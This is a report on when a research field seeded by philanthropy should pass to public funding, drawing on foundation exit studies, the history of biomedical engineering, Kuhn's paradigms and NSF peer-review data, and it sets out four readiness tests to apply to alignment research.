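# When a research field started by philanthropy should pass to public funding, and how far alignment research meets the criteria

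## What does it mean to hand a research field over to public funding?

A research field is a group of researchers who work on a shared set of problems, together with the journals, training, funders and institutions that support them. In quite a few fields, a foundation or a rich donor paid for the first laboratories, fellowships and meetings, and government agencies took on most of the cost only later. Foundations that start fields often hope for this transfer, because governments have far more money than any donor and can keep paying for decades. Whether it works depends on the state of the field at the time and on which public organisation is supposed to take it over.

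This question now applies to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Outside the AI companies, a small number of private donors paid for much of the field's early growth.

### Seed funding, exit and hand-off

Seed funding is early money that lets a field start before other funders will pay for it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that has funded a good deal of alignment research, looked at young fields from bioethics to American geriatrics. It concluded that the obvious ways to build a field (workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres) often work.

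American public health is an early example. The Rockefeller Foundation's *How Do You Build a Field?* describes a campaign against hookworm that began in 1909 and relied on physicians who split their time between the campaign and their own practices. The foundation then paid for a school at Johns Hopkins to train full-time public health officers. Local and later state boards of health employed such people and worked with the federal Public Health Service. This is the foundation's account of its own success, but in its telling, the public bodies that would later support the field grew up alongside it.

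An exit is a foundation's decision to end its support for a field, whether or not anyone replaces it. A hand-off is a full or partial exit in which public funders take over the main cost of the field. The receiving body is the public organisation that would pay after a hand-off. A foundation's board can vote to exit on its own, but a hand-off also needs a willing receiving body. Evidence on what happens to fields after an exit is poor, and *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2017) calls the literature on foundation exits "painfully thin".

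Biomedical engineering is probably the clearest example. The Whitaker Foundation, which dates from the mid-1970s, chose the field because its committee expected that spending most of its money there quickly would have a large effect. In 1991 it decided to close in 2006. According to *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005), it then raised its spending to $70 million a year, supported nearly 2,000 students and faculty, and helped to double the number of academic bioengineering departments. Much of this comes from the foundation's own communications director, and the grantees' accounts are more informative. Peter Ma, who worked on scaffolds for growing cartilage, said he had not been ready to compete for money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when Whitaker funded him. Darrell Irvine, who won one of the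 last grants in 2003, thought NIH would almost certainly have turned him down then, but expected his new results to persuade it.

The field had long received public money, though. Physics Today's *New NIH Institute Seeks to Serve Physicists and Engineers in Medicine* (2001) reports that NIH grants for bioimaging and bioengineering came to more than $1 billion in 1999, over ten times Whitaker's annual spending. Chien, in a history of the new institute, credits NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) alongside Whitaker, which fits badly with the foundation's claim to have been for years the field's only organised supporter. But no part of NIH was responsible for bioengineers' work. Its nearly two dozen institutes mostly specialised in organs or diseases, and Ferenc Jolesz, who ran an imaging programme at a Harvard hospital, complained that applicants had to "fake it" and name a specific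 disorder.

After years of lobbying, Congress created the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB) in December 2000, but the law provided no funding. The president then requested $40 million in the budget, and NIH planned to transfer about $60 million of the $1 billion in existing grants from other institutes, leaving the rest in place.

So on the strict definition this was an odd hand-off, since public funders already paid most of the cost of the research. Whitaker had helped people enter the field by paying for first grants and new departments, and it is less clear who took over that role. NIBIB's remit included training young scientists, but Ma and Irvine had both already received a Whitaker grant when they turned to NIH, so we can't tell from their cases how the next cohort managed without one.

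Under shared funding, by contrast, foundations and government both plan to keep paying. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which maps the sky and publishes its data, started with $8 million from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and has drawn on both kinds of money for over 25 years (*Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, Issues in Science and Technology). Some institutions prefer shared funding. After philanthropy had funded its early work on ocean instruments, the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute decided to cap federal money at 25% of its revenue so that it could keep focusing on riskier projects (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2023, *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*).

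The funding burden can also shift back to philanthropists. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, helped pay for a telescope array that searches for signals from other civilisations. Murray (2012) reports in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* that Allen had to step in again when state and federal support for the observatory shrank in 2008. A foundation that counts on public partners should probably plan for this.

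### Why foundations go first

Adam Falk, president of the Sloan Foundation, gave the usual reasons why philanthropies fund work that governments don't at a meeting recorded in the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020). Philanthropies can tolerate more risk, though Falk acknowledged that this means tolerating actual failure, and that foundation boards "often love risky things that are guaranteed to succeed". Governments also tend to overlook new fields in which most of the researchers are young. Finally, some subjects fall between agencies, so nobody in government has the job of funding them. Falk and his colleague Evan Michelson repeat this last point in *A Vision for the Future of Science Philanthropy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, where they observe that work across disciplines rarely fits the categories of federal programmes. The bioengineers had this problem with NIH.

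Conn and colleagues say that tight budgets and closer scrutiny from Congress have made federal agencies cautious, so much of their money goes to projects whose scientific risk is already mostly resolved. But they also list very large federal gambles: more than 30 years of support for the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, over $10 billion for the James Webb Space Telescope, and some $3 billion for the Human Genome Project. No other funder could have paid for these. It is harder to get public money for a small, unproven idea that falls outside every agency's remit.

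Politics can also keep government from funding research, however mature the science is. After President Bush restricted federal support for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, Harvard scientists turned to private donors and, by Murray's account, raised over $40 million.

Early private money is meant to develop an idea until a cautious public funder will support it. Conn and colleagues report that the Kavli Foundation's endowed institutes win federal grants noticeably more often once they have tested an idea with Kavli money. This is plausible, but it is the impression of the foundation itself, which Conn used to run.

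The sums are larger than most people expect. Conn and colleagues estimate that philanthropy provided about $21.5 billion for basic and applied research at American universities and non-profit research institutes in 2021. The federal government gave the same institutions about $51 billion, so private money came to some 42% of the public figure. It was about 8% of all national spending on basic and applied research, business included. The total has three parts:

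- $7.0 billion in current giving to universities
- $4.8 billion from university endowments, the product of past gifts
- $9.7 billion at non-profit research institutes

The endowment part of the estimate is the least certain. Universities do not publish it, and the estimate relies on confidential figures from several of them. Conn and colleagues call such totals "more an art form than a precise science". In their later article in Issues in Science and Technology, they put the 2022 total at $22.4 billion, against $53.6 billion of federal money. Michelson and Falk reach a similar total, up to $20 billion, but they count only "at least $2 billion" in giving and attribute the rest to endowments. The overall scale therefore looks fairly secure, but its composition is much less certain.

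Murray's evidence suggests that little of this money starts new fields. She compared gifts above $10 million to American research universities with federal funding for academic research. Medicine, engineering and other fields close to application received 73% of the gift money and 56% of the federal money, while the physical sciences received 4% and 14%. Large donors mostly reinforced what government already favoured. Conn and colleagues similarly found that about two-thirds of both federal and philanthropic money went to biomedicine and health. Murray's data would miss small grants to obscure fields, the usual form of seed funding, so they do not refute Falk. But they do mean that $21.5 billion is a poor guide to the money available for starting fields.

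### Three kinds of receiving body

The federal government spent $92 billion on basic and applied research in 2021. Conn and colleagues trace $51 billion of it to universities and non-profits and about $32 billion to the government's own laboratories and the research centres it sponsors. This money funds work chosen in three quite different ways.

Grant agencies such as NIH and NSF mostly invite researchers to propose their own projects. Staff send each proposal to a peer-review panel, a group of researchers who score proposals. A few members read it closely, and the panel discusses the stronger proposals. The agency then funds roughly the best-scored ones until the money runs out, though its staff have some discretion. NIBIB is called an institute but mainly funds research this way.

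Mission agencies exist to do a particular job, for instance in defence or energy. Some rely on programme managers, officials who choose and steer projects directly instead of following a panel's scores. The model is DARPA, the American defence research agency, where a manager defines a technical goal, picks the teams, sets milestones and can stop funding a team that misses them. Managers usually stay only a few years. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) borrowed much of this design.

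Research institutes inside government hire their own scientists. NIH runs such laboratories alongside its grant programmes, and the UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry. Managers set the agenda to serve the government's needs, and Conn and colleagues note that this leaves less room for curiosity-driven research.

A field can be ready for one of these and far from ready for another. A panel needs enough qualified reviewers who are neither applicants nor their close collaborators, and those reviewers need to agree roughly on what good work looks like. If the field is too small, the agency fills the panel with people from neighbouring disciplines, who score proposals by the standards of their own fields. Applicants also need a track record, which Irvine lacked.

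A well-informed programme manager can fund an approach that most reviewers would mark down, provided the goal is concrete enough to set milestones. But when the programme ends or the manager leaves, the field may have no other funder, so a foundation that exits relying on a single programme takes a considerable risk.

An institute inside government can start work while its methods are disputed if ministers need an answer badly enough. It also gives researchers stable jobs. But it can rarely study questions that no department has asked, and it may struggle to hire when companies want the same people.

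### Alignment research and the four tests

Three subfields of alignment research matter here. Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves, especially where harm is possible. A typical question is whether a model can break into a protected computer network without human help. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A researcher might ask which computations lead a model to agree with a user's mistake, and whether altering them changes the answer. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. One question is under what conditions a goal-directed system would let people switch it off.

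This report uses four tests to judge whether a hand-off is likely to work. They draw on foundations' writing about building and leaving fields, and on work by historians and economists about how science develops and who pays for it. This includes Thomas Kuhn's account of paradigms, the shared problems, methods and model solutions that a field's members use to judge what counts as good work. Each test is graded as met, partly met or not met.

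- The settled-methods test is met when independent groups agree on the problems, the methods and which results count as progress, and partly met when they agree only on the problems.
- The results test is met when an outsider can check progress each year against measures tied to the problem, and partly met when there are only papers, tools or benchmark scores to count.
- The workforce test is met when enough senior researchers can lead publicly funded projects and new ones can train without the first funder's money, and partly met when only one of these holds.
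- The constituency test is met when a public body has the field in its remit and people who do not depend on the first funder would defend its budget, and partly met when only one of these holds.

A criterion that falls short of "partly met" is graded "not met". The pass marks are this report's own, not published thresholds, and a stricter reader could reasonably move them. For example, biomedical engineering only partly met the constituency test in the late 1990s, because radiology and engineering societies were lobbying hard for it but no NIH institute was dedicated to the field. A law of December 2000 created one, so the field then met the test in full.

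## How do foundations decide when to leave a field?

Foundations rarely leave a field because it has passed anything like these four tests. The most direct study of this question is Petrovich's *Exiting Responsibly* (2011), funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder. Petrovich did 31 interviews and reviewed documents on how foundations had ended their support for whole fields. Exits usually followed a change of leadership or a fall in the foundation's assets, and seldom a judgement that the field was ready. Petrovich also found it "disconcertingly common" for foundations to leave with little warning and unclear reasons.

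### What triggers an exit

Later researchers found much the same triggers. Behrens and Gordillo (2019), in *Foundation Exits*, surveyed members of Independent Sector, an American association of charities and foundations. Foundations most often attributed their exits to changes in their finances, leadership or priorities. Only 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed the survey, about one in ten of those invited.

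Ocean conservation gives a more detailed picture. Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy*, interviewed 47 people, mostly programme officers, with experience at 36 foundations, and then discussed the results with 41 people at a workshop. They sort exits by cause:

- In an embedded exit, the foundation sets the end date at or near the start, as with a time-limited grant that nobody expects to renew.
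- An organic exit develops along the way, perhaps because the board's interests move on, the work stalls, or it succeeds early.
- A forced exit comes from events the foundation doesn't control. One interviewee had seen a foundation lay off half its staff after a market crash, and another saw a programme close because a trustee died.

A hand-off fits best among the organic exits, whose many causes include the work becoming financially secure and a new funder taking over part of it. Le Cornu and colleagues also noticed that people who had ended time-limited grants often didn't think of this as an exit. So a foundation that supports a field through short grants could probably leave it without anyone deciding to.

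Outside evidence sometimes changes a decision to leave. For *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Barbara Kibbe interviewed 19 funders, grantees and consultants about more than a dozen exits. In one case, new leaders wanted to end an initiative after five years to make room for their own plans. An external evaluation advised them to continue, so they kept the parts that were working and put more effort into institutions that could carry on the work. In another case, staff learned about three weeks before a conference with all their grantees that the board had decided to leave the field. Nearly all of Kibbe's interviewees advised planning the exit at the start, but virtually none of the funders among them had done so.

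A fixed end date makes planning easier. It can also make a foundation concentrate on what will last, but it can cut off work that is going well, according to *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017). The California Endowment, a health foundation, commissioned this study of other funders' exits as it prepared to leave its ten-year Building Healthy Communities programme. The researchers interviewed 30 leaders from 17 foundations. They suggest fixing a date for a review, and deciding when to leave once the review has shown what remains to be done. Only a handful of the interviewees had seen a complete exit from a programme of this kind, so the advice comes mostly from people who were still planning theirs.

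### Would the field survive?

Petrovich gives foundations ten continua, or sliding scales, for predicting whether a field will survive without them, and questions to ask when assessing it. The study's main strength is its focus on the field, since most other guidance is about treating grantees well. A foundation can treat every grantee well and still leave the field with no funder. But the study's 31 interviews can't show how well the scales predict survival or which scale matters most, so the scales are better read as the judgement of experienced people.

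The MacArthur Foundation's *Ending*, a set of guiding questions for its own staff, comes closest to building such a judgement into routine practice. MacArthur may wind down a strategy because its time is up, because circumstances have changed, because it has succeeded early or because it is failing. Staff then take one of three routes, depending partly on how much damage the departure would do:

- They can simply end the strategy, typically with about a year's notice, if its networks and projects would not face "catastrophic disruption" without the money.
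- What MacArthur calls an exit may take two or three years and includes a plan to limit the harm to grantees.
- A legacy phase typically lasts two to five years and can pay for infrastructure or prepare the ground for work by others.

Staff must also record what the strategy achieved, the evidence for it, and the risks to grantees, partners, the area of work and MacArthur's own reputation. They flag grants that have run for ten years or more. These requirements are sensible, but they don't cover who will pay for the work afterwards.

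Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, drew on published literature, focus groups, interviews with foundation staff and nonprofit leaders, and their own experience at American foundations. They set out seven elements of a responsible exit:

1. be clear about goals and conditions for leaving when entering the field
2. write an exit plan with a timeline
3. communicate often, in both directions
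4. build fair relationships with grantees
5. plan from the start for how the work will continue
6. give the foundation's own staff what they need to manage the exit
7. record and share the lessons

Only the fifth deals directly with whether the work survives, and it is mostly about strengthening grantees and avoiding sudden cuts. A later summary, *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (2026), acknowledges that funders would like to leave once their goals are met, but "more often, we move on hoping to leave positive momentum". It also acknowledges that no funder can guarantee a field's future.

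Foundations may be poor judges of that future. In Behrens and Gordillo's survey, all six foundations that had done field-building work during an exit, such as convening meetings and paying for publications, thought they had made enough progress, but all six nonprofits funded by foundations that did such work disagreed. The researchers could not match grantees with their funders, so the two groups were probably describing different exits, and unhappy grantees may have been more likely to reply. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a complete split. Every foundation with a view on its exit plan also said the plan had worked, and many gave as their only reason that they had a plan.

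Grantees and programme staff tend to describe progress favourably because they want the money to continue. To partly correct for this, one researcher interviewed by Cao Yu and colleagues advised asking people who know the work well but whose salaries don't depend on the foundation. For a research field, these might be scientists in neighbouring disciplines or officials who use the results.

The first funder's prominence can also discourage other funders. In more than half of Kibbe's cases, the foundation had led the field as well as funding it, and it had often created or expanded organisations that then depended on it. One funder told her that "our central presence in the field actually made attracting other funders more difficult". This is a problem for seed funders generally, because the first funder of a new field is nearly always central to it. Other funders may assume that a field with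 one or two large donors, as alignment research had in its early years, is already taken care of.

### Does public money still follow?

Petrovich's interviewees doubted that public money still follows foundation money as foundations have often assumed. Their scepticism may partly reflect the timing of the study, which came out soon after the 2008 financial crisis, when government budgets were strained and foundations had lost a good deal of their wealth. But little in the later work contradicts them. Behrens and Gordillo found five foundations that had helped grantees look for new money during an exit. Four introduced grantees to other foundations, and two recommended a government source. Two of the foundations they interviewed said that the search for replacement money was difficult and didn't always succeed.

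The ocean funders were more hopeful. Some advised working closely with governments before leaving, or showing the results to possible successors to see who might take over. These were only suggestions, and Le Cornu and colleagues' list of 52 "best practices" mixes advice with things funders had actually done. The list also includes not exiting at all. Several people at their workshop argued that long-term funding should be the norm, which would point towards shared funding instead of a hand-off.

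### The tools for leaving

Foundations have a fairly standard set of tools for leaving a field, but very little evidence on which of them work. GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013) describes practitioners as working by trial and error because they lacked a solid basis for good practice. The evidence has improved little since then. None of the later studies compares similar fields that foundations left in different ways, or follows fields for years afterwards. Foundations also seldom review their own exits, and only one of the four that Behrens and Gordillo interviewed had evaluated an exit with its grantees once it was over.

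Funders also paid for most of this research. The California Endowment wanted help with its own exit, and two of the three researchers on that study worked there. Behrens and Gordillo prepared their survey for the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which was spending all its money in order to close. Kibbe worked at the same foundation. Le Cornu and colleagues interviewed only donors, including staff of the two foundations that funded them, although they disclosed this and set up an outside committee to manage the conflict. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it does mean that the advice describes what funders think a decent exit looks like, with limited evidence from the people left behind.

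The first step is **early notice**, so that grantees can plan for the exit. A foundation tells them that it is leaving, why, and when the last payment will arrive. The foundations in the survey most often reported giving two to three years' notice, while nonprofits were more likely to report a year or less. Among the foundations, 53% said that the grant agreement mentioned the exit, compared with only 6% of the nonprofits. The samples don't match, which may explain some of the gap, but a foundation may also believe it has given notice when it has only hinted. A representative of the Mott Foundation told Cao Yu and colleagues that a funder should say "yes", "no" or "we don't know", and never "maybe". Bell and colleagues point out that notice can also come too early and alarm people before anyone can answer their questions. Vague rumours of an exit could lead a research group's best staff to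 leave well before the grant ends.

Foundations usually make **tie-off grants** next. These are final grants, often over several years, that give recipients time to replace the departing funder. Petrovich advises three or more years of support after the announcement. Half of the surveyed foundations made final grants of $250,000 to $500,000, the upper end of their usual range. One foundation in Kibbe's study found the money by cutting every unit's budget by 25% and putting the savings into a transition fund. Staff could apply to the fund on behalf of grantees they were about to leave.

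Foundations disagree about what a final grant should pay for. Some switch to general operating support, which grantees can spend on anything, because it gives them the most freedom to adapt. But grantees found this the hardest kind of money to replace. A university group that uses a flexible final grant to hire permanent staff may be worse off when the grant ends than one that used the time to gather the preliminary results a public agency wants to see. The Whitaker grants helped Darrell Irvine gather such results in bioengineering.

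**Tapering** means reducing payments in steps, so that the grantee has to replace a little of the money each year. About half of the surveyed foundations that made multi-year exit grants did this. Bell and colleagues recommend steps over at least a year, and one foundation in Kibbe's study took five years after grantees objected to its plans. Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, then president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, recalls in Bridgespan's *It's hard to exit* (2013) that four years was too short for leaving one area, especially because the other major funder left at the same time. Four years is longer than Petrovich's minimum, so the number of years alone is a poor guide to whether an exit is long enough.

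Some foundations, including Whitaker, spend more as the end approaches instead of tapering. A leader at the Annie E. Casey Foundation, which funds programmes for children and families, warned Cao Yu and colleagues that this can mislead grantees into thinking the funder means to stay. Whitaker at least set its end date well ahead. It made some of its last grants in 2003, twelve years after the decision, whereas the surveyed foundations took four years on average from decision to last grant, and ten at most.

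With **matching**, a foundation pays part of its grant only if the grantee finds another funder to put up an agreed share. During an exit, this is an early sign of whether anyone else is willing to pay, and if no other funder comes forward in the first year, the foundation still has time to change its plans. Matching can cause trouble when the departing foundation's money counts towards another funder's matching requirement, because the grantee may then lose that funder's grant as well. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American organisation that advises foundations, suggests that the remaining funder allow a grace period.

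**Pooled funds** combine money from several funders and award it through a single process. If one funder leaves, its share has to be replaced, but the staff, grantees and rules can stay the same. Cao Yu and colleagues describe a looser version, funder collaboratives, in which programme officers introduce their grantees to other foundations. These collaboratives work best if they begin long before anyone leaves, but few of the foundations had spent much staff time working with other funders from the beginning. A joint fund also gives funders a place to tell each other about their plans, which might have helped in Lavizzo-Mourey's case. Programme officers have told the Center for Effective Philanthropy that one funder's unexplained exit can lead boards elsewhere to doubt the field too, so it matters that the departing funder explains its reasons to its peers.

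**Continued convening** is the cheapest tool and probably the easiest to overlook. A foundation that has organised a field's meetings, and perhaps settled its disputes, can keep doing so after its grants stop, or hand the job to someone else. One funder in Kibbe's study discovered only on leaving that its grantees had relied on foundation staff to bring them together and had nobody to take over. It offered them a consultant, and they then had to scale back what they expected to do together. The Marguerite Casey Foundation asked local people to choose a person or organisation to bring grantees together. In a research field, a scholarly society or a regular conference with its own income could do this job.

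### Where foundation practice falls short of the four tests

Foundations' exit guidance covers the results test best. MacArthur staff have to cite evidence of what a strategy achieved, and several of the foundations that Cao Yu and colleagues studied collected data on progress and used it to decide how to leave. But a foundation's final evaluation happens once and mainly serves its own board, and one ocean funder dismissed some exit evaluations as "puff pieces". The results test requires that an outsider can check progress each year.

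What foundations call capacity building is a rough equivalent of the workforce test. In the survey, 64% of foundations said they had built up their grantees' capacity during the exit, but only one of the 18 nonprofits that answered said the same. When it happens, it mostly means help with fundraising, leadership and management. A research field could have well-run organisations and still lack enough senior scientists who can win and lead a public grant. Whitaker's support for students, first grants and new departments came much closer to what the test requires.

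None of the guidance deals with settled methods. Some foundations rely on a theory of change, a written account of how a programme's activities should lead to its goals, and the Hazen Foundation used one to choose which of its grantees' abilities most needed to last. But a theory of change records what a funder and its grantees believe, whereas the settled-methods test requires independent groups to agree. The gap is understandable because most of this advice comes from community programmes, advocacy and conservation, where a new funder doesn't need a peer-review panel to score proposals. Anyone applying the advice to a research field has to add the settled-methods test.

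In practice, foundations neglect the constituency test more than any other, leaving it until late even though they know it matters. Much of the guidance says to find other funders, and the ocean funders mention governments specifically. Yet few foundations began early, only two in the survey pointed grantees to public money, and none of the MacArthur questions mentions a successor. Finding a new funder is also not enough, because a public programme needs people outside the field who will defend its budget when money is tight, and winning them over takes a long time. Bioengineers and their allies lobbied for years before Congress gave them an institute. A foundation that starts this work only when it decides to leave will typically have about four years before its last grant.

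## Does a field need settled methods before public funders take over?

Foundation guidance doesn't cover settled methods, so the case for requiring them has to come from the history and sociology of science. Fields whose members agree on methods seem to attract more money. But reviewers in those fields disagree about individual proposals roughly as much as reviewers elsewhere, so agreement matters less than expected, or in a different way. How much it matters also depends heavily on which kind of public body takes over.

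### Research before a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn spent a year among social scientists and noticed how openly they argued about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom did, although he doubted that they had firmer answers. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he attributed the difference to paradigms, and traced each one to an achievement that the whole community recognised, such as Newton's *Opticks*. Before *Opticks*, some schools held that objects gave off particles of light, others that light was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye itself gave something off. Each writer had to build the subject up again from its foundations.

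Kuhn's more detailed example is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters thought attraction and friction were basic and put off studying conduction. Others gave repulsion equal weight, and a third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Most of them read one another's work, but they had no shared way to decide which effects mattered. Some of the fluid theorists tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then won over most of the field.

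Franklin's theory still couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, and electricians kept arguing over whether there was one fluid or two. But they soon agreed that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and moved on to more precise and specialised work. So a field can have settled methods while large questions remain open, provided its members agree on what would answer them.

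Kuhn called his distinction between the periods before and after a first paradigm "much too schematic", and two of his exceptions are relevant to when a field should pass to public funding. Biochemistry grew out of specialties that were already mature, so it could start with their standards. Biomedical engineering probably did too, which may help explain how NIH could spend so much on it before it had an institute. Kuhn also thought that specialist journals, societies and university courses usually appear when a science accepts its first paradigm, but he excluded fields such as medicine and law that exist to meet an outside need. Such fields, including alignment research, can have busy conferences long before their members agree on much.

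### Two theories of readiness

In *Criteria for scientific choice*, first published in 1963, Alvin Weinberg (1964) asked how a government that can't afford everything should choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography. Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had to live with such choices. He separated internal criteria, which come from within a field, from external ones. The two internal criteria, as given in Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, are whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are really competent. The external criteria are technological, scientific and social merit, and the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three in Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters* (1964).

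A field needs to do well on both sets of criteria to have a strong claim on public money. But it can be "ready" in Weinberg's sense without having a paradigm in Kuhn's. Electricity was ripe for progress when the Leyden jar appeared, even though researchers still disagreed about nearly everything.

In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn tied a field's maturity to outside goals much more closely. They argued that some sciences arrive at a closed theory, one so stable and complete that small changes can no longer improve it. Economic or social purposes can then guide further research, because the theory no longer determines what to study next. They called this finalization, from the Latin *finis*, meaning purpose or end. *Finalization in Science* (1983), a collection of essays in English, concludes that society may then direct work that scientists used to direct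 themselves. The thesis had already caused a bitter debate in Germany from 1976 to 1982.

If the thesis is right, a field should finish its basic theory under funders who don't direct the research, and agencies with practical goals should then take over. Critics doubted that any theory is complete in the required sense, in which case few fields would qualify for the handover. A weaker version of the thesis seems more useful. An official who wants a result from a mature field can expect researchers to know roughly what work would produce it. In an immature field, the official can name the problem but has to trust someone's hunch about how to approach it.

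### Does agreement attract money?

In the early 1970s Lodahl and Gordon surveyed professors and department heads in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. They asked them to rank seven fields by how much researchers in each field agreed on laws, theories and methods, and respondents gave similar rankings. When they compared budgets, the physical sciences had much more money, both from their own universities and from outside, and the gap remained after adjusting for department size and quality. To explain the gap, they argued that governments and voters can more safely count on results from a well-developed science.

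This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. It covers two physical and two social sciences, so it can't separate the effect of agreement from that of almost any other difference between the groups, such as the cost of equipment or the military value of the results.

Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, used this and later work to warn his own field, the study of organisations, that its disagreements were costing it money. He and Moore had followed budgets on two campuses of a large state university. Departments in more settled fields did better even after the researchers allowed for each department's power within the university. Because they looked at changes over time, differences in starting budgets can't fully explain the result. Pfeffer also thought the process reinforces itself, because settled fields win more money and can then do more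 of the work that produces agreement.

In an earlier study, Pfeffer, Salancik and Leblebici found that in fields with less agreement, a university's NSF grants depended more on whether it had someone on the advisory board, after allowing for the size and quality of departments. Reviewers who lack shared standards seem to rely partly on personal connections. If a foundation hands an unsettled field to a grant agency, the money may go to people the reviewers already know, who may not be those the foundation had been supporting.

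Pfeffer also thought that people create much of the agreement in a field deliberately. Political science ranked last of the seven fields in Lodahl and Gordon's survey, but by 1993 it had adopted many of the methods of economics, and Pfeffer judged it one of the more settled social sciences. He suspected, though he said historians should check, that consensus in such fields came from a close network of people who took the powerful positions and imposed their views. A dominant seed funder could easily create consensus in a similar way by supporting only one school of thought, so the settled-methods test requires agreement between independent groups.

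The replies were heated. Van Maanen (1995), in *Style as Theory*, objected to what he saw as a call to narrow the field's topics and theories, and cast Pfeffer as an arsonist and himself as a volunteer firefighter. Pfeffer (1995), in *Mortality, Reproducibility, and the Persistence of Styles of Theory*, opened his answer by recalling how vicious that season's American election campaigns had been. Ratle, in *The never-ending 'paradigm debate' in Organisation Studies*, later blamed both men's rhetoric for helping to keep the debate unresolved.

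Pfeffer warned that without some agreement on basic questions, organization science was vulnerable to a hostile takeover. Yet more than ten years later, *Making a life in the field of organization science* (2007) found that the field still had "many flowers", or different approaches. Business schools employ these researchers largely to teach, so the field can live with its disagreements as long as students keep coming. A field that depends mainly on research grants can't rely on teaching to support it in this way.

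### Measuring agreement from text

Pfeffer mostly relied on surveys and rough proxies, such as dissertation length, on the theory that people who share assumptions need fewer words to explain themselves. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, looked for agreement in the words researchers use. They took the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles from eight disciplines, a 5% random sample of articles published between 1991 and 2011. They then split the articles into seven three-year periods.

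Their measure of consensus uses Shannon entropy, which is high when a field spreads its text evenly over its vocabulary and low when it keeps returning to the same words. If a field uses V different words, and each word makes up a share p of the text, then:

H = −Σ p log p

consensus = 1 − H / log V

Here log V is the highest possible entropy, reached when every word is equally common. Suppose a field has only four words. If each makes up a quarter of the text, the score is 0. If one makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the score is about 0.32.

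Evans and colleagues also compared each period with the one before on two measures. They measured what they call rapid discovery by how much the set of words changed. They measured stability by giving more weight to common words, to see whether a field's central vocabulary stayed the same. They expected a settled field to have a stable core and a fast-changing edge.

On average, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. The consensus scores also followed the usual ranking of disciplines, with economics and psychology above sociology and political science. The rapid discovery scores departed from that ranking, with chemistry and biology above physics, and sociology and political science above economics and psychology.

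I would be cautious about applying this measure to a young field. Researchers can share a vocabulary without agreeing, particularly if it comes from one funder's calls for proposals. The amount of text may also affect the scores. In the last period the physics sample had about 983,000 words and the sociology sample about 58,000. Longer samples pick up more rare words, which raises the maximum entropy and can make a field look more settled. Evans and colleagues got similar results from other samples, which is reassuring, but the measure is probably safest for following one field over time with samples of equal length.

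Text is also weak evidence of how much researchers agree on new work. Evans and colleagues recall that Stephen Cole found consensus in the knowledge that undergraduate textbooks cover, but little difference in consensus between hard and soft disciplines at the research frontier, where grant reviewers have to judge proposals.

### Two sets of reviewers, the same proposals

In 1981 Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published the best-known experiment on whether grant reviewers agree. They took 150 proposals that NSF had recently decided on, 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of each group. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then repeated the postal review with new reviewers, about four for each proposal. Harnad (1985) describes this design in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, which disputes the conclusions Cole, Cole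 and Simon drew.

The two sets of average scores correlated at 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics. If NSF had funded the top-ranked half of the proposals, about a quarter would have been funded under one set of scores and rejected under the other. Coin tosses would have produced different decisions for half of them, so the researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

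Harnad thought this was exaggerated. The new reviewers didn't decide anything, and NSF staff also read the reviewers' comments. NSF had funded only 36% to 41% of new proposals in these programmes in 1975, so an even split between funded and rejected proposals didn't represent its real choices. Above all, counting the reversals adds nothing to the correlations, which would have been higher with more reviewers. He also thought some disagreement between scientists is healthy.

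The point about numbers can be checked. Lee, in a Kuhnian critique of research on peer review, gives the agreement between single reviewers in the same three NSF programmes, probably from the same experiment. If two single reviewers agree at r, a standard formula predicts that two groups of k reviewers will agree at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For groups of four, the predictions come close to what the researchers observed:

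| NSF programme | Two single reviewers | Two groups of four, predicted | Two groups of four, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dynamics | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Solid-state physics | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Economics | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

By the same formula, chemical dynamics would need about 27 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.9. Harnad is right that more reviewers would reduce the noise, but no agency could provide that many, so most of the noise remains.

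Economists agreed slightly more than chemists and physicists. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the experiment didn't repeat the panel that NSF also used for economics. But Lee gives similar figures for the Australian Research Council, 0.21 for the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 for the physical sciences. So a shared paradigm doesn't seem to help reviewers agree on which proposals are best.

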